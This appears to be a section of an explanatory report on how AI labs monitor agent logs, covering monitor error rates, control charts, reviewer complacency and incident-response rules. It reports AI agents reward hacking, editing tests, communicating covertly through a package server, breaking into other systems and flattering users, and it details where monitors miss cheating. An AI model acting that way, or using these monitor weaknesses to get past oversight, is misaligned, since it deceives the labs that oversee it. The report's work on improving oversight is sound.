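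A second monitor could recheck whatever the first one flags. If its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's and it also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, only about 14 of the 1,410 false flags would remain. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that its three best models all wrongly flagged the same 3.5% of harmless transcripts. If their errors were independent, each model would have to wrongly flag about a third of harmless transcripts to produce that much overlap, which seems unlikely for the best models in the study.

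The paper presents the 3.5% as a sign of consistency, and it is a good result for a benchmark. But at that rate, 141,000 harmless runs would produce almost 5,000 false flags that three models had confirmed.

### How reliable AI readers are

Critics object that log analysis has the same weakness as the evaluations it is supposed to check. If an AI model cannot be relied on to do a task, it may be no better at judging another model's attempt, and checking the judge requires another judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Their reply is plausible, but the measured error rates of AI judges vary widely.

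*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six off-the-shelf models as detectors of reward hacking on about 5,000 examples from six public datasets. The models wrongly flagged between 2.2% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 35.3% (GPT-5 Nano) of the harmless examples. On Anthropic's 141,000 harmless runs, these rates would produce roughly 3,100 and 50,000 false flags. The real numbers could be lower, because the researchers often paired cheating and honest answers to the same task, and ordinary runs may be easier to recognise as harmless.

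More important for labs, the four strongest models with full results did worse on transcripts of agents using tools over many steps. Their accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower, and the share of real cheating they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Those datasets differed from the others in several ways, so length or tool use may not be the cause. But they are the closest match to the transcripts a lab most needs to monitor, and the researchers had already excluded any transcript over 32,000 tokens.

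A lab can raise a monitor's threshold to reduce false flags, but the monitor will then miss more cases. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, held its detectors to a 1% false-flag rate. One detector caught 92% of shortcuts overall, but only 71% in tasks where the agent could edit the tests. The assumption that a monitor with a 1% false-flag rate misses nothing is therefore optimistic.

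The worst figures come from *BenchShield* (2026), in which a model judged 40 transcripts without any records from the machine that hosted the agent. It missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. The sample is too small to show much about AI readers in general, but the result suggests that some cheating leaves too little trace in a transcript for any reader to detect. A reader may also need to see the scoring program and the host's log.

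Other results are much more favourable. *EvilGenie* (2025) found AI judges "highly effective" at spotting cheating on programming tasks. People checked every case that any of its methods flagged but assumed the rest were honest, so the study measured false flags better than misses.

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 found 92% of the flaws that Kirgis and colleagues had identified by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%. GPT-5 also flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. Some of these apparent mistakes may be matters of judgement, because the two human-checked reviews, by the researchers and by the Amazon team, disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

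Even with those error rates, two-thirds of GPT-5's flags were correct, because half of the tasks were flawed. If only one task in 100 had been flawed, about 2% of its flags would have been correct. A lab therefore cannot expect a monitor's flags to be correct as often as in a published test when it runs the monitor on its own logs, where incidents are much rarer.

It makes more sense to measure a monitor on the lab's own transcripts. Dubois and colleagues advise having people label a sample that includes unflagged cases, to find what the monitor misses. They also recommend making the monitor cite the passage behind each flag, because AI readers sometimes report content that is not there. UK AISI got more reliable results by having its model judge one message at a time instead of a whole transcript, though this method may miss a plan spread over many messages.

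### Comparing new counts with a baseline

An unreliable monitor can still reveal a change. If it wrongly flags about 2% of runs every day and then starts flagging 4%, something has probably changed, even if most of the flags are false. To use a monitor this way, staff need to know how much the daily rate of flags normally varies.

Suppose a lab carries out 1,000 runs a day, and its monitor flagged an average of 20 a day while the approved version was in use. If runs are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count, a measure of how much it varies from day to day, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4.4. A control chart plots each day's count against limits three standard deviations above and below the average, here about 33 and 7. If nothing has changed, a count falls outside these limits on fewer than one day in 300. A count below the lower limit may mean that the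 monitor has stopped working.

If the average doubles to 40 flags a day, the count will probably cross the upper limit of 33 on the first day. If the average rises only to 25, the count will exceed the limit on about one day in 20, so staff may wait three weeks for an alarm.

A cumulative sum detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the excess from each day. Staff choose a reference value halfway between the normal average and the smallest rise they want to detect, here 22.5. Each day they add the difference between the count and 22.5 to a running total, which they reset to zero if it goes negative:

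S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 22.5)

Here x_t is the count on day t, and S_t is the running total. The lab investigates when the total exceeds 20. In the invented example below, the rate rises on day 3.

| Day | Flags | Flags minus 22.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 23 | +0.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 28 | +5.5 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 24 | +1.5 | 11.0 |
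| 7 | 27 | +4.5 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 25 | +2.5 | 18.0 |
| 9 | 29 | +6.5 | 24.5 |

No single day comes near the control chart's limit of 33, but the running total crosses 20 on day 9. With these settings, a rise to 25 flags a day triggers an alarm after eight or nine days on average, and false alarms occur less than once a year.

In real logs, runs that share an environment tend to fail together, so the count varies more than the formula predicts. Staff should therefore set the limits from the variation they have observed. They should also keep the baseline fixed to the approved version, so that a slow rise in the count does not become part of it.

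A new version of the monitor can change the count even when the agent has not changed. Dubois and colleagues recommend revalidating a monitor whenever its underlying model changes. A lab can do this by running the old and new monitors on the same stored transcripts and using the difference to adjust the baseline.

### A stable total that hid a rising class

Even a well-made chart can fail to show a change if it counts the wrong thing. OpenAI found a sharp rise in serious unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data that an agent was not supposed to share, during a training run in which the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant.

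Suppose, for example, that a monitor flags 100 cases a week, of which 98 are trivial, such as an agent leaving a stray note for itself, and two are serious. Months later it still flags 100 a week, but 20 of them are serious. A chart of the total would not show the increase, but a separate chart of serious cases, with an average of two and an upper limit of about six, would show it clearly.

Staff therefore need to sort flags by severity before counting them. They have to choose the classes in advance, which is difficult because they cannot foresee every kind of behaviour. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, had expected agents to trade messages through a package server. OpenAI found the rise in a retrospective review, after improving its methods for recognising this behaviour. Dubois and colleagues suggest an "other" category for monitors that sort transcripts, which helps staff notice behaviour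 they had not planned for.

Splitting the total into many classes also makes false alarms more frequent. If a lab keeps 40 charts, each with a 0.3% chance of a false alarm on any day, at least one will raise a false alarm on about 11% of days. A few broad severity classes are therefore better than dozens of detailed ones. Some events, such as an agent obtaining administrator rights, need no chart because a single case justifies an investigation.

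### Three faults that evaluations did not catch

Even a lab that regularly tests its models can take weeks to recognise a change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. All three came from changes to the software and servers that run the models, not from a new model.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the system shared out traffic made the problem much worse, and in the peak hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because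 the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server.

On 25 August a faulty setting on some servers began corrupting text, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Around the same time, Anthropic released new code for choosing each word. This triggered a bug in another piece of software that sometimes produced completely wrong choices. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking the bug until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

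Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation and did not investigate until late in the month. Its evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random inconsistency.

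An overall score was unlikely to reveal the first fault. If a model normally gets 80% of test questions right but only 60% on the wrong server, sending 0.8% of requests to that server lowers the score by 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. The lab would need around 250,000 questions for the fall to be twice the typical chance variation.

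Counting short requests on servers meant for long ones would have been far more sensitive than a general score, because the expected number was presumably close to zero. The same is true of counting Thai characters in answers to English questions, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Such specific checks work well for faults that someone has thought of, while a general score may detect unexpected faults, but only large ones.

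Anthropic also admits that it lacked a clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to a routine-looking traffic change made that day. A dated list of changes beside a chart of complaints might have made the link obvious.

On 4 September, Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing fault and withdrew the word-choice code from one model, Haiku 3.5. It withdrew the code from Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing user reports that matched the bug. That evening it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its public notice, *Model output quality* (2025). Checking every other model that used the same code as soon as staff had found the bug in one might have shortened the eight-day delay.

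Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. But when complaints about Claude Code began in March 2026, the company again had trouble telling them apart from normal variation.

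## Why researchers stop reviewing logs that look stable

Sampling plans and control charts help only while someone reads the logs they select. Even a diligent researcher may stop after finding nothing week after week, because she has less and less reason to continue. If she does continue, she becomes more likely to miss a problem when one appears.

### When reading stops paying for the reviewer

The reviewer's choice can be written as a simple formula. It is an illustration, and real researchers do not decide this way with a calculator. Reading a batch of logs is worth her time if

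p × H × s > C

where p is the chance that the batch contains a finding, H is the harm the lab avoids by catching it now, s is the share of that harm that would fall on the reviewer, and C is the cost of reading.

Suppose a weekly log review takes three hours, and catching a problem early saves the lab 1,000 hours of repairs and repeated tests. The reviewer would have done 50 of those hours herself. On average, the review saves her time only if the chance of catching a problem is above 6%, but it saves the lab time as long as the chance is above 0.3%.

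She has to estimate the chance from experience. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to do this. If she starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n reviews without a finding, the expected chance of one in the next review is

∫p(1−p)^n dp ÷ ∫(1−p)^n dp = 1/(n+2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

| Clean reviews so far | Expected chance of a finding | Expected saving for the reviewer | Expected saving for the lab |
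|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.2 hours | 83 hours |
| 15 | 5.9% | 2.9 hours | 59 hours |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5 hours | 10 hours |

After 15 clean weeks, the burden of reviewing the logs outweighs the benefit the researcher can expect, but the lab would want her to continue for more than six years. This difference is due entirely to s, and it grows when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did when agents broke into other companies' systems.

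### Old reviews of a changed system

Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of a finding is the same in every review. A hundred clean reviews are evidence about the system as it was when they were done. If an engineer gave the agent a new tool after the 97th review, only the last three cover the system now in use. After three clean reviews, the rule puts the chance of a finding in the next one at 20%, compared with 1% after a hundred.

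An estimate of 20% is too high for most changes, because the rule starts from a 50% chance and few changes cause trouble. A lab with a change register could start from its own history instead. If one in 50 past changes had caused a problem, the chance that a new change had caused one would be about 2%. That is twice the estimate from 100 clean reviews and well above the lab's threshold of 0.3%, but it is below the reviewer's threshold of 6%, so correcting her mistake about the evidence would not be enough to keep her reading.

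A researcher can overestimate how clean the earlier reviews were, because missing a problem looks the same to her as there being none. If she catches only half of the problems, then after 100 reviews in which she found nothing, the expected chance of a problem in the next log is about 2%, rather than the 1% it would be if she caught them all.

### Experiments on steady automation

Psychologists have studied how people monitor a system that rarely surprises them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. Depending on the condition, the share of malfunctions the routine caught either stayed constant, at a low or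 high level, or alternated between the two every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing failures of the routine with constant reliability than of the one with variable reliability. When watching the routine was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference.

The second result is more useful to a lab because researchers usually review logs alongside their own work. It suggests that the participants were still able to concentrate but were focusing on the tasks that seemed to need it. In the formula's terms, the other tasks had raised the cost of checking.

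### Experiments on rare targets

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested people on a task somewhat like screening airport baggage. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Wolfe and his colleagues proposed that people give up each search sooner when they keep answering, correctly, that nothing is there.

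Those figures come from *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, a reply in which Fleck and Mitroff disputed the cause. In their 2007 experiment, 20 young adults looked for a tool among up to 18 photographs of toys, clothes and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Misses without the correction key | Misses with it |
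|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the key, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly, out of habit. People without the key slowed down after a miss even though nobody had told them they had missed anything, which supports this conclusion.

Later work suggests that hasty answers are only part of the cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts that explanation only in some circumstances. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, cite eye-tracking studies in which people often never looked directly at the rare target, and were more likely to reject it when they did. In their own experiment, 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials, and a quarter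 of the trials were followed by a question about whether they had been thinking about something else. Most of the analyses attributed more than half of the rare-target effect to mind wandering. This finding relies on people's own reports of their thoughts, and the targets appeared in 10% of trials, far more often than serious incidents appear in a lab's logs.

People miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The six affected runs in Anthropic's July review were about 35 times rarer than the 0.15% threshold.

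*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, so experience and longer inspection do not seem to remove it. Before those studies, Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would carry over to radiology, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan while their own participants took under three seconds per picture. They also cited a study that found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy.

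### People checking the work of AI agents

Unlike looking for a hammer in a picture, reading a transcript takes minutes or hours, and the reader may not know what a problem would look like. Studies of people who check AI agents are closer to the work of a lab, though they are small and recent.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six Python tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a "silent" defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

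The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in their solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed. Frequent users of AI agents were no better at finding defects than infrequent users, but better Python programmers found more.

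A visible failure may make people more attentive for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, and one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This comparison is weak because the second group had only six people and some tasks were much harder than others. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

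Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom described the calculation in the formula. They checked less when the stakes were low, time was short, or the system had done well before. One said of an AI tool, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." These interviews are the closest evidence here of people giving up on checking. Participants in the experiments had to keep looking, so those results explain why people miss problems but not why they stop opening the logs.

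A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps. In the first, participants missed small but important errors. One believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, though the browser showed two. In the last study, a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people with the old display.

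Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's reasoning in much the same way. A transcript that reads sensibly from step to step can therefore reassure a reviewer who has not checked any of them.

### Deadlines, credit and ownership

How much of the harm a reviewer bears and how much time she has both depend on her employer. There is some evidence that deadlines reduce checking. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry. Anthropic's vetting of training environments fell behind in spring 2026. The company had automated the first review of every environment, but a person still had to rule on each one that the monitors flagged, so more environments meant more rulings, whether or not the number of reviewers grew.

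Labs plausibly give more credit for results than for checking, but this is mostly conjecture. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. Their position paper does not measure how labs promote or pay people. A laboratory study, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. How often a target appeared still had a stronger effect than the reward for finding it. Credit for checking logs might therefore help without fully making up for how rarely reviewers find anything.

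Unclear ownership lowers s further, because each person can reasonably expect someone else to act. The 2026 incidents fit this explanation. The on-call staff at OpenAI who found the message board on 27 June were responsible for an alert, not for deciding that agents could safely run there. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the internet connection. It is conjecture that staff left the logs unread because they thought reading them was someone else's job, as neither company has said so.

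Legal exposure might discourage researchers from writing down a suspicion, or from looking for one. A note that an agent may have reached the internet is a document that a court or regulator could later obtain. When Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unexpected traffic before 23 July, a written concern that nobody had acted on would have been awkward to disclose. Legal exposure could also encourage record-keeping, since a record of prompt action would help a company defend itself.

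### Flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

The evidence is better for false alarms. *Humans and Automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic systems, names false alarms as a common reason people neglect such systems. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the event is, so most alarms are false. In the previous section's example, only one flag in 236 was real, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag would have been right more than 99% of the time.

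Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat for rewards until late in training, and it then built up its monitoring to prevent this kind of failure. The monitors correctly flagged flawed training environments, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags.

Anthropic does not say how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed, or why. They may have been tired, hurried or mistaken about a subtle fault. They may also have become sceptical after many false flags, which the company's plans hint at. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work more closely with environment owners to make its systems more precise.

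Reviewers here would have been wrong to dismiss flags by default, because flawed environments were common, as the April freeze showed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and a monitor catches 80 of them but also flags 90 (10%) of the 900 sound ones. Nearly half of its 170 flags are correct. A reviewer used to a job where almost every flag is false, who kept the same habits, would dismiss many real faults.

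She would also be slow to learn of her mistake. A flawed environment harms the model gradually, alongside many other environments, and the resulting bad habit may appear weeks later with nothing to connect it to a particular flag she dismissed.

### Unease that lost to good test numbers

Even when a reviewer notices something, it may not be enough for anyone to act on. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

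Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, whose job is to talk to each new model at length, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy, and the company had no evaluation that measured it.

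OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update that had tested well. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company thinks the problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. The A/B test therefore measured user approval, which the model had been trained to increase.

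Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* puts more weight on the lack of a test for sycophancy. Both are right about this update, but the testers' unease is easier to credit in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, points out that strange models are common during development, that a lab checks something like hundreds of signals before a release, and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky". OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders cannot tell how much the testers' unease should have counted.

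The decision could also make testers look less carefully next time, though this is conjecture. They have less reason to investigate a vague concern if it cannot delay a launch. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good.

### Normalisation of deviance

A whole group of competent people can look at the same warning repeatedly and agree that it is acceptable. Incentives and tired attention do not explain this, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets and hot gas escaped.

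Engineers had seen damage to these rings after earlier flights, beginning in 1981, although the design allowed for none. But the shuttle had come back safely, and their analysis suggested a margin of safety, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights returned with more damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable next to the one before. This resembles a baseline that staff keep updating.

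Critics think Diane Vaughan let the managers off too lightly in her account of the Challenger accident. The evening before the flight, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that an explanation based on culture leaves out power. Vaughan's idea, the normalisation of deviance, is also easier to apply after an accident than to test before one, because every complex organisation tolerates some anomalies, most of which never hurt anyone and are rarely written about.

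Normalisation fits some of the two labs' cases better than others. It may describe Anthropic's dismissed flags, if reviewers had gradually come to see a certain kind of fault as normal, but the company does not say that they had. It fits the message board at OpenAI less well, because the leaders there had not heard of the board and so could not have got used to it. The sycophantic update is closer to the critics' view of Challenger, since some experts raised a doubt and the people with the authority to launch overruled them.

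### When skipping is the right decision

Some logs are not worth reviewing, and researchers are right to skip them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that checking an agent's work can take longer than doing the task oneself, which defeats the purpose of using the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees often chose to check less, explaining that this saved time and let them attend to something more important.

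The programming experiment gives a rough idea of how long it takes to find a silent defect. Participants spent five minutes longer on the tasks where they fixed one. If we optimistically assume that five extra minutes would always expose a defect, and that one task in 100 had one, a reviewer would spend more than eight hours to find each defect. That time is well spent if the defect could let an agent out of its container, but wasted if it would misplace a label on a chart that only its author will see.

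Skipping review is harder to defend when the only reason is that the logs have been quiet. A lab has a better reason if the harm H in the formula is small, because nobody will use the result and the agent has no tools that could affect anything else, or if the chance p is low, because nothing has changed since someone last read the logs carefully. Both conditions need checking, since OpenAI and Anthropic each mistakenly thought their agents could not reach the internet. After checking, a lab could reasonably decide not to read the transcripts of a text-only model doing arithmetic until someone changes its prompt, tools or scoring program.

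## Assigning review and acting on what it finds

A lab that lets researchers skip some logs has to make sure somebody reads the rest. It can't rely on goodwill for this, so it needs to put in writing who reads each log, when and for how long, and who has to act on a finding.

### A procedure for reviewing logs

The lab first names one owner for each log and a deputy to cover absences. The owner can delegate the reading but is responsible for making sure it happens, so nobody can assume that someone else is doing it. A server shared by many runs needs its own owner, because people who run a single test have little reason to look beyond their own transcripts.

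The owner then decides what triggers a review. Every entry in the change register that affects tools, permissions, network access, scoring or monitors should trigger one, because past clean reviews provide little evidence about a tool that an engineer added yesterday. Scheduled reviews are still necessary, since nobody registers the accidental changes that training makes. A new model should also trigger a check of the monitor. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* points out that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, while the monitor applies the old rules until someone updates them.

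Next, the lab sets aside time for reading transcripts, such as three hours every Tuesday with no other work. In the flight experiment by Parasuraman and his colleagues, people monitored a reliable system well only when they had nothing else to do. Setting hours works better than setting a number of transcripts, because a quota encourages reviewers to rush. If the queue is too long for the hours set aside, the owner should report the backlog and ask for more readers.

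The reviewer records which transcripts she opened, how long she spent, what she was looking for and what she found, even if she found nothing. Without this record, an unread log looks the same as one that was read and found clean. She should read the tool calls and replies before the agent's account of them. According to Help Net Security, people who review an agent's code tend to accept the intentions the agent states in its write-up.

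The lab also has to write down the grounds on which a reader may dismiss a flag, since Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some that were correct. Three grounds seem reasonable:

- Evidence from outside the agent's reasoning, such as a network log, shows that the event did not happen.
- An entry in the change register allowed it.
- The monitor misread a passage, which the reader quotes.

A reader should not dismiss a flag just because the agent believed it was in a simulation, the monitor is often wrong, or someone let a similar flag pass last week. Dismissing flags because similar ones were let pass would gradually make small anomalies seem normal.

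Serious flags need a second reader, who sees the evidence before the first reader's conclusion. If each reader catches half of the problems and their mistakes are independent, together they catch three-quarters. They will catch fewer if they share assumptions, so the second reader should come from another team, outside the project. Both must agree before dismissing a serious flag, but either can escalate it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff found a message board and advised that the run could continue, but a second reader might have disagreed.

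### Planted test records

A lab can find out how often readers miss problems by planting test records among the real ones and counting how many the readers catch. Test records are invented or copied transcripts with a known problem.

Suppose staff plant 20 records over three months and reviewers catch 14. The best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but with so few records the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60–79%. A clean review is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss some problems. In the earlier example, staff who read 1,410 runs and found nothing could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.21% of all runs were affected. If they catch only 70% of problems, that limit rises to 0.30%.

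Planted records can test monitors in the same way. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts for this, and it is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. These methods test only the software, so a lab also has to give planted records to its human reviewers.

Staff should add planted records, which test the reviewers, to the review queue and not to the log, because they would make the log untrue. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of them. Reviewers treat every suspicious record as real until they have written down a decision, because otherwise they might dismiss a real incident as a test. The keeper of the list then tells them whether the record was planted. The keeper also has to be on call, so that a planted record doesn't shut down a real experiment.

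### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have shown screeners artificial threats for more than 20 years. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener sees a threat, she presses a button, and the software displays whether it was artificial. It also notifies her if she misses an artificial threat.

Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger concluded in 2005 that an airport could use results from test images of threats to assess individual screeners only if it pooled a large amount of data and used a large library of realistic threats. It would also have to allow for the difficulty of each image, since an object is harder to recognise from an unusual angle or in a crowded bag. Assessments of transcript reviewers need the same allowance, because a reviewer who misses three subtle records may be better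 than one who catches three obvious ones.

Planting threats may also keep people alert. In a 2007 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching with frequent targets and full feedback. Scattering a few planted records among the real ones may not be enough. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who could not correct their answers still missed many targets when a tenth of the pictures contained one. Planting records at that rate would take up a tenth of a lab's reading time, so a short burst of planted records at the start of each session looks more practical.

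The method tests people only on threats that someone thought to include. This limits AI labs more than airports, since nobody at OpenAI foresaw the message board. A convincing fake 10,000-word transcript is also harder to make than a picture of a knife. An organisation can also run such a programme without using it much. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Transportation Security Administration did not have complete results from its airports.

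### How drug laboratories review audit trails

Inspectors have found a similar problem at drug companies, where some laboratories repeated a test until a batch passed and then deleted the failed results. An audit trail would record this, but someone would have to review it to find out.

The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity compares reviewing an audit trail to checking the crossings-out on a paper record. Under the guidance, whoever reviews a record should review the changes to it at the same time. For production and control records, the reviewer is the company's quality unit, which must approve them before the batch is released. If the regulations say how often staff must review certain data, staff should review the audit trail for those data on the same schedule. Otherwise the company sets the frequency after assessing how critical the data are, what other controls exist and how an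 error would affect the product.

The British medicines regulator's guidance, also from 2018, lets reviewers use an exception report instead of examining every login and keystroke. An exception report is a validated search for entries that the company has defined in advance as abnormal. The reviewer has to sign and date the review and state whether she found any problems.

Annex 11 of the European Union's rules on manufacturing medicines covers computerised systems. The 2011 version contains little about review except that companies should do it regularly. The European Commission opened a draft revision to comments from July to October 2025. The draft has more specific provisions on review, including that reviewers should not have been directly involved in the work. The final wording may differ.

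The most useful idea for an AI lab is to make a decision depend on the review. A lab could refuse to use a test score in a safety decision until someone had read a sample of the transcripts and signed a statement of what they found. This would give people a reason to read the transcripts before a deadline, when they would otherwise be most tempted to skip them.

Exception reports are less useful in an AI lab than in a drug company. A drug company knows what a deleted test result looks like, but an AI lab often doesn't know what its next problem will look like, so its staff also have to read some logs without searching for anything specific. A drug company can also hold a batch of pills in a warehouse until someone has checked the record, while an AI agent can do harm during the run itself. Drug companies expect outside inspectors to ask for evidence of these reviews, whereas AI labs have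 mostly set and checked their own rules.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

Weekly reviews are too slow when an agent escapes from its container. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment themselves. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

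This rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had decided to stop it. Under the new rule, it would probably have stopped if the alert counted as severe, because the responders had confirmed the activity and so could not have shown that the flag was false.

Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much responders can find out in half an hour. Suppose a lab would lose 200 hours of work to a pause and 20,000 to a breach. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the flag is real is above 1%. In the earlier example only one flag in 236 (0.4%) was real, so pausing for every flag would waste more work than it saved. But if a half-hour check clears 90% of the false flags, about one in 25 (4%) of the remaining flags is real, and pausing for those is worthwhile.

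eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the halt as immediate, though in OpenAI's wording a person still has to order it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes several layers of automated checks that come before the human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, high-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes where paging is switched on, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

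OpenAI says false alarms are too common for round-the-clock paging on all its systems. Only alerts from training its most advanced models can page staff at night. Other alerts page staff only during working hours, and paging is off for internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could therefore wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, far longer than the agents needed to gain administrator access at Hugging Face. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity behind a critical alert if nobody rules the alert out within 30 minutes.

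### Severity levels and reports from staff

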